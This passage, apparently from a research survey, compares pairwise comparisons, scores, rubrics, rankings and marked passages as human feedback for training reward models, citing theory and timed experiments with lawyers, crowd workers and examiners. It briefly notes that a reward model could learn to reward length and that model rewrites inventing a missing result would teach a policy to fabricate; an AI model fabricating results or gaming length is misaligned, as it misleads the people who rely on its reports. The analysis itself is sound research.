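Zhu and colleagues studied a case closer to reward modeling, where the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and the learner receives n rankings that someone has already collected. The error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many rankings. But their error bounds show no benefit from longer rankings. The bound for the full ranking likelihood gets worse in proportion to K², where K is the number of items in each ranking, and they attribute this to a loose proof. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Lee, Yi and Oh later proved that longer rankings can reduce the number of samples needed under the Plackett-Luce model. In their experiments,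 however, splitting the rankings into pairs worked better than using the full likelihood. Zhu and colleagues had proved that the full likelihood gives estimates with less variance, but that proof applies only in the limit of large samples and when the Plackett-Luce model is exactly right, so the experiments don't contradict it.

### Whether the gain depends on the Plackett-Luce model

All of these theorems on rankings assume the Plackett-Luce model, so the benefit of longer rankings may partly be an artifact of that assumption. The model is equivalent to assuming that an expert forms one independent, noisy impression of each output and then ranks the outputs by these impressions. The amount of noise doesn't depend on how many outputs there are.

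The first assumption looks doubtful for long reports. Shah and colleagues expect noise to increase with the number of items shown. With an hour's reading per report, rankings of four give about 1.8 times as much Fisher information per hour as separate pairs. Information falls with the square of the noise, so the advantage disappears if ranking four reports makes the expert's impressions about a third noisier, which seems quite possible after four hours of reading.

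Independence fails when some outputs resemble each other. Suppose reports A and B are equally good but take different approaches, and B′ is nearly a copy of B. The Plackett-Luce model gives each report a one-in-three chance of coming first. An expert torn between the two approaches would put A first half the time and B and B′ at the top together the other half. Either ranking gives little more information than a single comparison of A with B, but the model treats it as evidence from three separate impressions. This problem is realistic because reports written by one policy often share an approach.

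Saha and Gopalan note that splitting rankings into pairs can give arbitrarily inconsistent estimates when the rankings don't follow the Plackett-Luce model. The estimates may then settle on the wrong scores however much data the learner has. A developer can check how serious this is by asking some experts to rank sets of reports and others to compare isolated pairs from the same sets. If the two groups order the pairs differently, the format is affecting the verdicts.

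### Whether scores must be richer than comparisons

An expert's scores for reports A and B show which one the expert rated higher, but the comparison alone doesn't reveal the scores. The data processing inequality states that no calculation on a set of data can add information about whatever produced the data. Scores therefore seem to carry at least as much information as comparisons. Wang, Liu and Jin start from this point but prove that learning from comparisons is only slightly harder. Their method turns comparisons into approximate rewards by comparing new outputs with one fixed reference. It consults the human only when the remaining candidate reward functions disagree, and it requires knowing how score differences translate into win probabilities. In 2026, Xie and colleagues applied the argument to rubrics. They argued that rubric labels are richer than preferences because the labels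 determine a preference between two outputs, while a preference doesn't show which criteria each output met.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues had already answered the general form of this argument in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). The inequality applies only if people compare two things by scoring each one and checking which score is higher, and Shah and colleagues argue that people don't do this. In crowdsourced tasks such as estimating ages from photographs, comparisons derived from people's scores typically contained more errors than direct comparisons. On this account, scoring and comparing are different measurements, each with its own noise, and neither is necessarily more informative.

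Xie and colleagues are still right that a set of rubric labels contains more information than the preference derived from it. But that preference may not be the one the expert would have stated. If no criterion covers overlap between training and test data, the rubric total won't reflect the flaw in report C, but an expert comparing C with B could notice it. The weights may also be wrong, and two reports with equal totals count as a tie even if the expert would clearly prefer one.

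A finer scale doesn't guarantee more information either. A 0-to-10 scale can record up to 3.5 bits. Yet if the noise in one reviewer's score has 2.45 times the variance of the quality being measured, as in the estimate for NeurIPS, and both are normally distributed, the score carries

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{1}{2.45}\Big)\approx 0.25 \text{ bits}$$

about the quality of the paper. Letting reviewers use decimals would leave that almost unchanged.

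Shah and colleagues then asked how much less noisy comparisons must be to give more accurate estimates than scores. In their model, a score equals an output's true quality plus normal noise with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison reports the sign of the quality difference after adding normal noise with standard deviation σ_o. With n judgments spread evenly over d outputs, the average squared error per output is σ_c²d/n for scores. For comparisons it is σ_o²d/n times a factor that depends on the noise and the range of qualities, but not on n or d. Collecting more data therefore doesn't change which format is more accurate. That depends on the noise levels, so Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise in both formats on a few items with known answers before collecting the rest.

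Their theorem doesn't give a usable threshold, because its bounds on that factor are too far apart. When qualities range from −1 to 1 and σ_o is 1, the upper bound is more than 500 million times the lower one. For two outputs of similar quality, Fisher information gives a more precise threshold. Two scores carry 1/(2σ_c²) about the quality difference, and one comparison carries 2/(πσ_o²), so the comparison is more informative if σ_o is less than 1.13σ_c. An expert who compared by subtracting one score from the other would have a σ_o of 1.41σ_c, and the scores would be more informative, as the data processing inequality requires. Direct comparison has to be at least 20% less noisy than subtraction to be more informative than the two scores.

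In this calculation, the expert reads the same two outputs under both formats. The theorem instead counts judgments, which favors comparisons when outputs are long, because a comparison requires reading two outputs and a score only one. The model also leaves out differences in strictness between experts, which add noise mainly to scores.

### Choosing which outputs an expert sees

Comparing each report only with the one before it, as an expert working through a stack might naturally do, is one of the worst ways to choose pairs. Shah and colleagues describe a set of comparisons as a graph, with a node for each output and a line between any two outputs that someone compares. If the lines form a single chain, errors accumulate along it, and the total squared error for d outputs and n comparisons grows at least as fast as d³/n. It grows only as d²/n if the comparisons cover all pairs evenly or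 link every output to one central reference.

The reference design suits long reports because it needs no more reading than the chain. For 20 reports, both take 20 readings and 19 comparisons. If the expert records the size of each preference and the noise is the same throughout, the chain leaves 3.7 times as much squared error as the reference design. Once the expert has read the reference, each new report takes 65 minutes and yields up to 1 bit, or 0.92 bits an hour. That is slightly below the rate for rankings of four, but the expert has to keep only two reports in mind at a time. A reference of middling quality would avoid too many comparisons in which one report is clearly better. Saha and Gopalan also build their algorithms around a single reference output.

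Optimal design chooses the sets by calculation. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, represent each output by a list of d features and assume that its score is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. Their method chooses how often to show each set S of K outputs, written π(S), by maximizing

$$\log\det\Big(\sum_{S}\pi(S)\,A_S A_S^{\top}\Big)$$

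where the columns of A_S are the feature differences between the outputs in S. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. Suppose the features are novelty and rigor. If every comparison is between reports that differ by one unit of novelty and nothing else, the determinant is zero, because the judgments reveal nothing about the weight on rigor. If half the comparisons are between reports that differ only in rigor, the determinant rises to 0.25, and a 90-to-10 split gives 0.09.

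One hundred outputs contain 3.9 million sets of four, so in each round the method looks at a random sample of sets and shifts probability towards the most informative set in the sample. Thekumparampil and colleagues proved that the share of wrongly ordered pairs falls exponentially with the number of rankings, and faster when the quality gaps are larger. On Nectar, a dataset of ranked chatbot answers, their method cut the number of rankings needed to about a tenth.

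The method would probably save less on research reports. The features have to capture what makes a report good, but automatically computed features may reflect its topic and style better than whether it lacks a control. The method also can't favor close pairs, because its criterion uses only the features, not the scores. It also ignores reading time. A version that accounts for expert time would divide the information in each set by the time needed to read the reports the expert hasn't yet seen, which would favor sets that share reports.

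### Feedback in words

Theory about written feedback is newer and mostly concerns a learner that tries to solve a problem, receives comments and tries again. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) model a learner that never sees a score. It holds a set of hypotheses about the problem and discards any that a comment contradicts. They measure a problem's difficulty by the longest series of attempts in which the learner could still be badly wrong about the value of each new attempt, despite the feedback on all previous ones.

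They apply this measure to a solution with L steps, where each step has |S| options and only one sequence is correct. The last column of the table gives the formulas' values for L = 12 and |S| = 5, leaving out constant factors.

| Feedback on each attempt | Growth in difficulty | Twelve steps, five options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is correct | \|S\|^L | 244 million |
| Which step is the first wrong one | \|S\| × L | 60 |
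| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 12 |
| The full correct solution | Constant | 1 |

With only a verdict, the learner may have to try nearly every combination. If it knows the first wrong step, it can work out the steps one at a time, and a correction gives it the right step immediately. If an expert took an hour to read each attempt, step labels would require roughly 60 hours of reading and corrections 12. Switching from verdicts to step labels would therefore achieve most of the possible saving.

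Xu and colleagues also proved that language feedback is never harder to learn from than scores, by their measure, if it separates hypotheses at least as well as scores would. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers, that the learner can tell which hypotheses a comment contradicts, and that the comments don't systematically point away from the truth. In tests on Battleship and Minesweeper, a language model using their method earned more reward than one that simply reasoned about each move.

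A learner can also misread a comment and discard the right hypothesis. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) addresses this with a method that tests each requirement it extracts from the feedback before relying on it. On a movie recommendation task with at most 20 attempts, the method succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 42% for the best ordinary prompting method. It also handled misread feedback better than a learner that accepted every requirement immediately, provided it could reliably detect false requirements.

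Training a reward model on critiques differs from the setting these frameworks study, where every comment helps the learner solve the one problem it is working on. The twelve-step example also has a single right answer, whereas a research question can have many good reports, and a reward model has to judge reports on questions it has never seen. The critique that report C tests its classifier on training data is very informative about C. It helps with other reports only if the reward model infers the general rule that training and test data should be separate, and there is no theoretical estimate yet of how many critiques that would take.

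## Timed experiments that set comparisons against scores and rubrics

In theory, the choice between comparing and scoring depends on how noisy experts' judgments are in each format and how long each format takes them. *JudgmentBench* reports both for lawyers judging AI-written legal work. Other researchers have timed crowd workers and school examiners, and their results don't all favor the same format.

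### Lawyers judging AI-written legal work

The experiment used 30 tasks that Harvey, a legal AI company, had compiled, such as summarizing a credit agreement or drafting counterarguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the outputs from prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. For each task, a lawyer saw one output from each level and either scored all three with a rubric or compared all three pairs. The 51 lawyers alternated between formats from task to task and never used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

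| | Rubric scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |
| Pairs in the intended order (win rate) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.150 | 0.908 |

Tied rubric scores count as half a win. The lawyers could not declare a tie when comparing.

The correlations exaggerate the difference between rubrics and comparisons because they describe groups of lawyers, not individuals. For each task, the team combined the judgments of about 17 lawyers per format before checking the order of the three levels. If errors are independent, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time when single comparisons are right 66.9% of the time, but only about 64% of the time when single verdicts are right 54.2% of the time. Pooling therefore widens a gap of 13 percentage points to 29. The correlation widens it further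 because, with three levels and no ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The win rates are more useful to a developer who can pay only one expert per pair.

Two lawyers chose the same quality level only 55% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the outputs. GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time. The team deliberately made the pairs hard, rejecting ways of varying quality that made the differences more obvious, because comparisons would have scored near the maximum on easy pairs.

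The win rates also give a rough estimate of the information rate. By the measure 1 − H(p), a comparison that is right 66.9% of the time gives 0.084 bits about which output is better, and two rubric scores that give the right order 54.2% of the time give 0.005 bits. Scoring three outputs orders three pairs, so in each format the time per pair is the median time for one judgment. Comparisons therefore yield about 0.044 bits a minute and rubrics about 0.001, a ratio of roughly 40.

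This calculation assumes that the intended order is the true one, that errors are equally likely on every pair, that ties are equivalent to guesses and that the three pairs in a task are independent. The ratio is also very sensitive to the rubrics' win rate, because that rate was barely above chance. If it had been 58%, the ratio would have been 11. The calculation counts only the overall ordering, but the rubrics had 13 criteria on average, so each score also came with about 13 labels showing what the output did and didn't do.

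### Length and the supplied rubrics

In 99.3% of the pairs, the higher-quality output was also the longer one, so always picking the longer text, without reading either, would have given a far higher win rate than the lawyers achieved. The lawyers clearly didn't always pick the longer text, but length may still have influenced them.

To find out, the team brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons that they had made before. The excellent output stayed the same, while the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had previously been shorter. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The team modeled the two rates as

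$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

where L is the part of the advantage associated with length and Q is the rest. This gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage. The estimate is imprecise, since the 95% interval for the remaining share runs from 6% to 57%. It also doesn't show that the lawyers were biased. A longer memo may cover more exceptions, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker output.

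If the same share applied to all the comparisons, the win rate without length's contribution would be about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. Comparisons would then yield about five times as many bits a minute as rubrics instead of 40 times, and most of that remaining advantage would come from speed. This adjustment is one-sided, because the team didn't estimate how much length had helped the rubric scores.

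The speed of the comparisons may partly reflect skimming. The gaps in length suggest that the three outputs for a task totaled roughly 4,000 words, which takes about 17 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. At the median time, three comparisons take less than 6 minutes and three rubric scores take 14. Comparisons matched the intended order 71% of the time in the slower half of the data and 65% in the faster half.

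Avoiding large differences in length isn't enough to fix this. The lawyers preferred the higher-quality output 64% of the time when the difference was smallest and 66% when it was largest, which suggests that they responded more to which text was longer than to how much longer it was. It would be safer to include many pairs in which the better output is shorter. Otherwise a reward model trained on the comparisons could learn to reward length, and the policy would write longer reports.

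The problem with the rubrics was different. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, often because both outputs met the criterion or both missed it. When the scores differed, the higher-quality output won only slightly more often than it lost. Excellent outputs beat intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and lost in 10.5%, and the rest were ties. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items addressed one of the six qualities in the prompt, but most of those addressed completeness. Legal experts had written these rubrics to check whether a piece of work served its purpose, and several outputs from one strong model may all do that. Rubrics written to distinguish between such outputs might have worked better.

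The intended order may also differ from what the best lawyers value. Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience preferred the higher-quality output in only 56% of comparisons, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. They may have been less careful or disliked the additional material in the longer outputs. Since the team trained no reward models, the experiment can't show which format would give one more information.

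### Crowd workers on seven simple tasks

In their 2014 paper on comparing and scoring, Shah and colleagues mostly used tasks with known answers, which avoided the problem of constructed quality. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 crowd workers and randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the higher number. To put the results on the same scale, they turned the numbers into comparisons and counted errors.

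| Task | Errors: comparing | Errors: scoring | Time: comparing | Time: scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Estimating ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
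| Identifying the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and had fewer errors in all seven tasks. For taglines and search results, which have no correct answers, "errors" means disagreements between workers. The times are medians for a whole task, and workers who judged items in pairs probably gave fewer answers, so the speed advantage per answer is likely smaller than it appears in the table.

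The advantage of comparing also varied greatly by task. Few people can name the frequency of a piano note, but many can hear which of two notes is higher. Comparing similarly cut errors in judging distances between cities from 46% to 17%, but for taglines, comparing hardly reduced disagreement.

Of the tasks Shah and colleagues tested, counting spelling mistakes is the most like checking a report for faults. Workers who had to give numbers spent almost nine minutes on eight paragraphs. Those who compared paragraphs took less than two and a half minutes but got 40% of the comparisons wrong, so they probably glanced at the paragraphs instead of counting. When five workers' answers were combined, scores gave slightly more accurate counts than comparisons did (squared errors of 0.350 and 0.358), but comparisons gave a better ordering. In the distance task, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons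 and 0.330 with scores.

Comparisons are fast because the judge can skip the search for faults. Skipping it does little harm when the difference is visible at once, as with the sizes of two circles. But a missing control in a research report is more like a spelling mistake, which the judge can easily miss without searching for it.

### Student essays, marked and compared

Exam boards are interested in the same choice because marking essays is expensive and examiners often disagree. Education researchers use a method called comparative judgment, in which several judges compare many pairs of essays and a statistical model such as Bradley-Terry turns the results into a score for each essay. They usually report reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between essays rather than judging error.

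Steedle and Ferrara (2016), in *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, found that a comparison took 94 seconds on average and a rubric score 119. But reaching a reliability above 0.80 took about nine judgments per essay. If each essay appears in nine pairs and each pair covers two essays, that is 4.5 comparisons per essay, or about seven minutes. In the same time, judges could have given each essay 3.6 rubric scores. Averaging k independent scores, each with reliability r, gives a reliability of

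$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With 3.6 rubric scores, combined reliability reaches 0.80 when a single score has a reliability of about 0.53. Comparisons therefore save time only if a single rubric score is less reliable than that.

In *Improving Self-Reflection Assessment Practices*, Coertjens, Lesterhuis and colleagues studied medical students' written reflections on their clinical experiences. A single rubric score had a reliability of only 0.39. Two scores together reached 0.56 and, by the course administrator's estimate, took about 24 minutes per reflection. Eight raters then compared 22 of the reflections in pairs. After each reflection had appeared in seven comparisons, reliability was 0.55 and the raters had spent 22 minutes per reflection, so comparisons and paired scores were about equally reliable for the time spent.

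Comparisons seem to have done better beyond that point. They reached a reliability of 0.70 after 28 minutes per reflection, while the formula implies that rubric scoring would have needed about 44 minutes. But the two kinds of reliability are not strictly comparable, and with only 22 reflections, the raters often saw ones they had already read. The first seven appearances of each reflection took about three minutes each, and the next three took about two.

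In *Marking reliability studies 2017* (Holmes, Black and Morin, 2017), history examiners compared exam answers in pairs, taking about five minutes per pair. The researchers estimated that, on one question, about four comparisons per answer predicted students' results on another part of the exam as well as one examiner's marks did, in a similar amount of time. Five comparisons did as well as two examiners' marks in less than half the time. However, the researchers assumed the marking time rather than measuring it, and the statistical model was close to failing with so few comparisons.

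Holmes and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Benton and Gallacher in which comparisons matched the predictive power of two marks per essay but took about as long as three. Benton and Gallacher then converted 17 examiners' marks into artificial comparisons of the same pairs, and these predicted other exam results at least as well as the real comparisons did. For these examiners, direct comparison was not inherently more accurate than marking, and the benefit came from combining many people's judgments.

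This conflicts with Shah and colleagues' results for crowd workers. Training may explain the difference. Examiners have practiced using a shared scale, whereas crowd workers have no scale for pitch. Experts judging AI-written research are probably somewhere in between. They know what good work looks like but haven't practiced scoring it on a shared scale.

### A shorter mark scheme at equal time

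*Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) is the most informative equal-time test, and it also includes a shorter form of scoring. Fifteen examiners judged English essays by 16-year-old students. In full marking, examiners place an essay in a level for each of two criteria and then choose an exact mark within each level. In the shorter version, they chose only the levels, from 0 to 6 for content and organization and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy. Full marking took 8.9 minutes per essay, the shorter version took 3.1 minutes per essay, and comparing a pair of essays took 3.7 minutes.

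The table shows the estimated time for 1,000 essays. Predictive value is the rank correlation with the students' marks on a similar essay in another exam.

| Judgments per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One levels-only score | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Two levels-only scores | 104 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Four comparisons | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| One full mark | 149 | Not measured | 0.60–0.64 |
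| Three levels-only scores | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Six comparisons | 183 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Ten comparisons | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

A single levels-only score took about a third as long as a full mark and predicted the other exam about as well. So the extra time examiners spent choosing an exact mark added little, probably because their judgments were noisy.

Comparisons needed about the same time as full marking to reach the same predictive value, as in the study of history answers. Levels-only scores needed less than half the time. One score per essay took 52 hours and predicted as well as four comparisons per essay, which took 122. Three scores per essay reached a predictive value of 0.71 in about half the time that comparisons took. However, Walland and Benton used different essays for each method, and the differences in predictive value among the new methods were not statistically significant.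 They also calculated reliability differently for scores and comparisons, so predictive value is the better measure for comparing the two.

Exam boards have to repeat comparisons because every student needs a fair grade. A reward model can learn from single comparisons of many different pairs, so it doesn't need a precise score for each training output. The number of comparisons per essay therefore overstates the expert time needed for reward modeling. Short scores still have an advantage, because they led to more accurate estimates per hour even though the examiners took almost as long to score one essay as to compare two.

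The results seem to differ from those of *JudgmentBench* mainly because of the scoring. The examiners had used the full version of their mark scheme for years, and the students' essays probably varied widely in quality. The lawyers applied a different checklist to each task, and one model had written all the outputs. Reward modeling looks more like the lawyers' situation in these respects. But scoring doesn't have to involve a long checklist, as levels-only marking shows. An expert can give two or three broad grades using clear descriptions of each level, which takes far less time and doesn't require anyone to list every relevant fault in advance.

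### Ranking more than two

Walland and Benton's examiners also ranked essays in packs of ten. Each pack took 30.6 minutes, or 3.1 minutes per essay, compared with 1.8 when they judged pairs. Sorting ten essays efficiently takes about 22 to 25 comparisons, so the two times can be used to make rough separate estimates for reading and judging. If reading speed and time per comparison were the same in both formats, the examiners spent about 1.5 minutes reading each essay and about 40 seconds on each comparison.

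A full ranking of ten essays holds up to 21.8 bits, so packs could record about 0.71 bits a minute, compared with 0.27 for pairs. Yet ranking did not produce better predictions. With each essay in three packs, at 153 hours per 1,000 essays, reliability was 0.80 but predictive value was only 0.58. With more than seven packs per essay, predictive value rose to 0.64. The choice of essays may explain some of this, since full marks also predicted slightly less well for the ranked set than for the compared set. Reliability can also look too high when judgments within a ranking share errors. Holmes and colleagues cite a similar warning about rankings split into pairs.

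In their own ranking experiment, Holmes and colleagues asked each examiner to put 60 history answers in order. To make this manageable, the chief examiner for each question first chose six or seven anchor answers that covered the range of quality, and the other examiners placed each new answer among them. The examiners reported spending 14.6 hours on average, or about 15 minutes per answer, with individual times ranging from 4 to 40 hours. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.59 with the chief examiner's, compared with 0.57 for ordinary marks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

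Annotators took less time to pick the best output than to rank several in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023). Six trained annotators picked the best of five summaries of a web article, then ranked as many of the top summaries as they wished. Agreement on the best summary, corrected for chance, fell from 0.59 with picking to 0.46 with ranking. But the annotators had used the picking interface for six months, and the ranking interface was new. Agreement recovered to 0.52 in the last 100 annotations, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the drop.

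An intermediate option is to name only the best and worst outputs. With four outputs, this orders five of the six pairs, all but the middle two. It could save most of the effort of telling middling outputs apart, but none of these three experiments timed it. None of them used long research documents either. The longest texts people ranked were exam answers and essays.

### When both outputs take an hour to read

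Comparing reports saves little time over scoring them with a rubric when each report takes an hour to read. Suppose an expert reads three reports and then judges them at the lawyers' median speeds. The total is 186 minutes with three comparisons and 194 with three rubric scores, so comparing saves only 4% of the time. The actual saving may be even smaller, because the lawyers' times already included some reading.

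Judging time may also grow with length. In Walland and Benton's study, comparing two essays after reading them took a little under half as long as reading one. If that proportion held for reports that take an hour to read, each comparison would take 25 to 30 minutes after two hours of reading, or almost two and a half hours per pair. Experts might well need those extra minutes to go back to the text and check details.

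Ranking would keep a smaller advantage if judging took longer. If each comparison takes 27 minutes, judging one pair of reports yields at most 0.41 bits an hour. Ranking four reports takes five comparisons and just over six hours, and yields at most 0.73 bits an hour. That is 1.8 times the rate for a pair, down from 2.2 times when each comparison takes five minutes. But most people cannot judge attentively for six hours in one sitting, and nothing in the exam studies suggests that ranking would achieve the full gain in practice.

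Experts could finish comparisons quickly by not reading everything, and this would be hard to notice because a mark on the winner looks the same whether it follows two hours of reading or a glance at the headings. In *JudgmentBench*, given one output the lawyers preferred and one they rejected, a simple statistical model using surface features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings would pick the preferred one about two-thirds of the time. The temptation to rely on such features is stronger with hour-long reports, where the most important faults may be in the code or the description of the data. If experts skim, comparisons may still look efficient in a timed experiment, while the reward model learns mainly what they noticed at a glance.

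## Timed experiments that add marked passages and reasons to a judgment

An expert who has spent two hours comparing two reports knows which passages decided the matter and what was wrong with them, but a plain comparison records only which report is better. Marking those passages takes extra time, so its value depends on how much the trained model gains from each added minute. Marks also make skimming easier to notice, since an expert who marks nothing after the first few pages may not have read further.

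### Marking passages while comparing two answers

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed annotators as they marked passages and compared answers. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, then wrote two long answers to each question. Four annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked their reasons on a list, which had 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as being too wordy or misrepresenting the source. They then chose the better answer and briefly explained their choice.

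Annotators took 419 seconds to compare a pair of answers and 455 seconds, or 9% longer, when they also marked passages. CH-Wang and colleagues think the difference is small because annotators already have to read both answers closely and work out what is wrong with them in order to compare them, so the marks mostly record what they have already noticed.

Still, the 36-second difference looks too small to cover the highlighting and ticking. Annotators marked about ten passages per pair and ticked about four reasons for each passage, and hardly anyone could make ten highlights and forty ticks in that time. Marking may have helped them decide faster, which would offset some of the extra work, or the two timings may not have been fully comparable.

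### How a rewrite turns a mark into training pairs

The Bradley-Terry loss compares two outputs, but a marked passage belongs to only one. CH-Wang and colleagues therefore had the model that wrote the answer produce improved versions of it. The model received its answer, the source document, and one annotator's marks and reasons. It fixed the disliked passages one at a time, from first to last, and wrote out the whole answer after each fix. If an automatic check found that a step had changed several places, the model restarted the sequence.

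If an annotator dislikes three passages in an answer, the model writes three successive versions. Each counts as better than the one before it, which gives three training pairs. Annotators disliked 4.7 passages per answer on average, so two answers yield 9.4 pairs from rewriting plus one from the original comparison, or 10.4 in total. Each training pair takes 44 seconds of annotator time on average, compared with 419 for a plain comparison.

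These counts overstate the gain because pairs from the same answer share most of their text, and no person confirmed that each rewrite was an improvement. CH-Wang and colleagues warn that the intermediate versions may be worse, because they can mix styles or goals.

Rewriting also works only if the model can fix the fault. The model can shorten a wordy paragraph, but it can't fix report C's use of training data as test data without rerunning the experiment. It could admit the flaw or invent a new result. A training pair with the invented result as the preferred version would teach the policy to fabricate.

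### What the trained models showed

CH-Wang and colleagues trained the same small model on different sets of pairs, using methods that don't need a separate reward model. The best known of these, direct preference optimization (DPO), keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but defines the score of an output y as

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This measures how much more likely the policy π is than the starting model π_ref to write y, and β is a constant. Training on a pair therefore makes the preferred output more likely relative to the other.

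Four annotators compared the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, and an automated judge did the same for 138. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Plain comparisons | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| First disliked passage fixed | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
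| Full rewrites: original against final version | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, random subset | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Full rewrites and stepwise edits both use the marked passages, so the format has to be tested against plain comparisons. Full rewrites lead plain comparisons by 147 rating points, which implies a 70% win rate, and stepwise edits lead by 169 points, which implies 73%. In a footnote, CH-Wang and colleagues credit the extra 9% of annotation time with raising the rating from 1612 for full rewrites to 1634 for stepwise edits, but both models needed the same marks, so this gain doesn't measure what the marks add.

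The larger number of pairs explains little of the gain, because a random subset of 277 stepwise edits did almost as well as all 1,303. Always fixing the first disliked passage worked less well, which suggests that marks should cover the whole text. That could be a problem if experts tire towards the end of a long report.

The evidence is thin because it comes from 277 marked answers and one small model. With human judges, stepwise edits led plain comparisons by 4 to 247 points (95% interval), so the true win rate could be between 51% and 81%. The models also started from different points, since those trained on rewrites had first learned to imitate the finished rewrites and the one trained on plain comparisons had not. The imitation step alone didn't improve the answers, but it may have made the later training more effective.

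A more serious gap is that no model learned from rewrites made without human marks, so some of the gain may come from the model revising its own work rather than from the annotators' work.

When all four annotators judged the same 100 items, they agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.47, but their agreement on the exact passages they marked and the reasons they gave was negligible. They could mark as little as they liked, so an unmarked passage may still be faulty. A reward model that treated every unmarked passage as good would learn from many false labels.

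### Marking every error of a given kind

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had earlier given crowd workers more specific instructions. The workers saw a question, some Wikipedia passages and a short answer written by a model. They marked any text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and any facts that the passages didn't support. They also noted missing information and wrote a corrected answer. In a separate task, the same workers compared four answers to a question and gave a preference for each of the six pairs. Each task took about 6 minutes per question, while writing an answer from scratch took about 15.

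Marking the errors in one answer took as long as comparing four answers only because the answers were short. If each answer took an hour to read, marking the errors in one would take somewhat more than an hour, and comparing four would take more than four hours.

The specific instructions also seem to have made the marks more consistent. Two workers agreed on whether a clause was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent 83% of the time, and on whether a sentence contained an unsupported fact 92% of the time. These figures include agreement by chance. The workers often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, so Wu and colleagues labeled whole clauses and sentences.

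They trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. For missing information, they created training pairs from the workers' corrections. An answer counted as more complete if it covered more of the passage sentences used in the corrected answer. This produced 6,821 pairs without further human work. The reward model trained on them ordered 70.9% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for a reward model trained on 14,981 human preferences. However, each model predicted its own kind of label, and a mechanical rule about completeness is probably easier to learn than people's overall preferences.

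The policy trained against the three error-specific reward models did only slightly better overall than the policy trained on preferences. Workers preferred its answer on 61 of 200 test questions and the other policy's answer on 49, with ties on the rest. Chance could easily produce that gap. The evidence that its answers were more complete was stronger, with 39 wins and 19 losses. It also made fewer factual errors than a model trained on human-written answers to all the training questions, even though those answers took far longer to collect.

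Information was missing from 75% of the answers that workers marked. Workers could point to the missing facts because they were in the Wikipedia passages. When a research report lacks a control experiment, there may be no passage to highlight, so the expert also needs somewhere to record what is missing.

### Earlier experiments on the reasons behind a label

In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to classify movie reviews as positive or negative and highlight phrases that supported the verdict. Adding the highlights multiplied the time by between 1.6 and 2.4 for three of the four annotators and by 4.5 for the fourth, although CH-Wang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that giving reasons adds little burden.

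To learn from a highlighted phrase, Zaidan and colleagues made a copy of the review without it and required the classifier to be less confident about the copy:

$$y\,(w\cdot x - w\cdot v) \ge \mu$$

Here x is the original review, v is the copy, and w is the classifier's weights. The label y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and μ is the required drop in confidence. Requiring this drop directs the classifier to the words that influenced the annotator, which it would otherwise need many more examples to infer.

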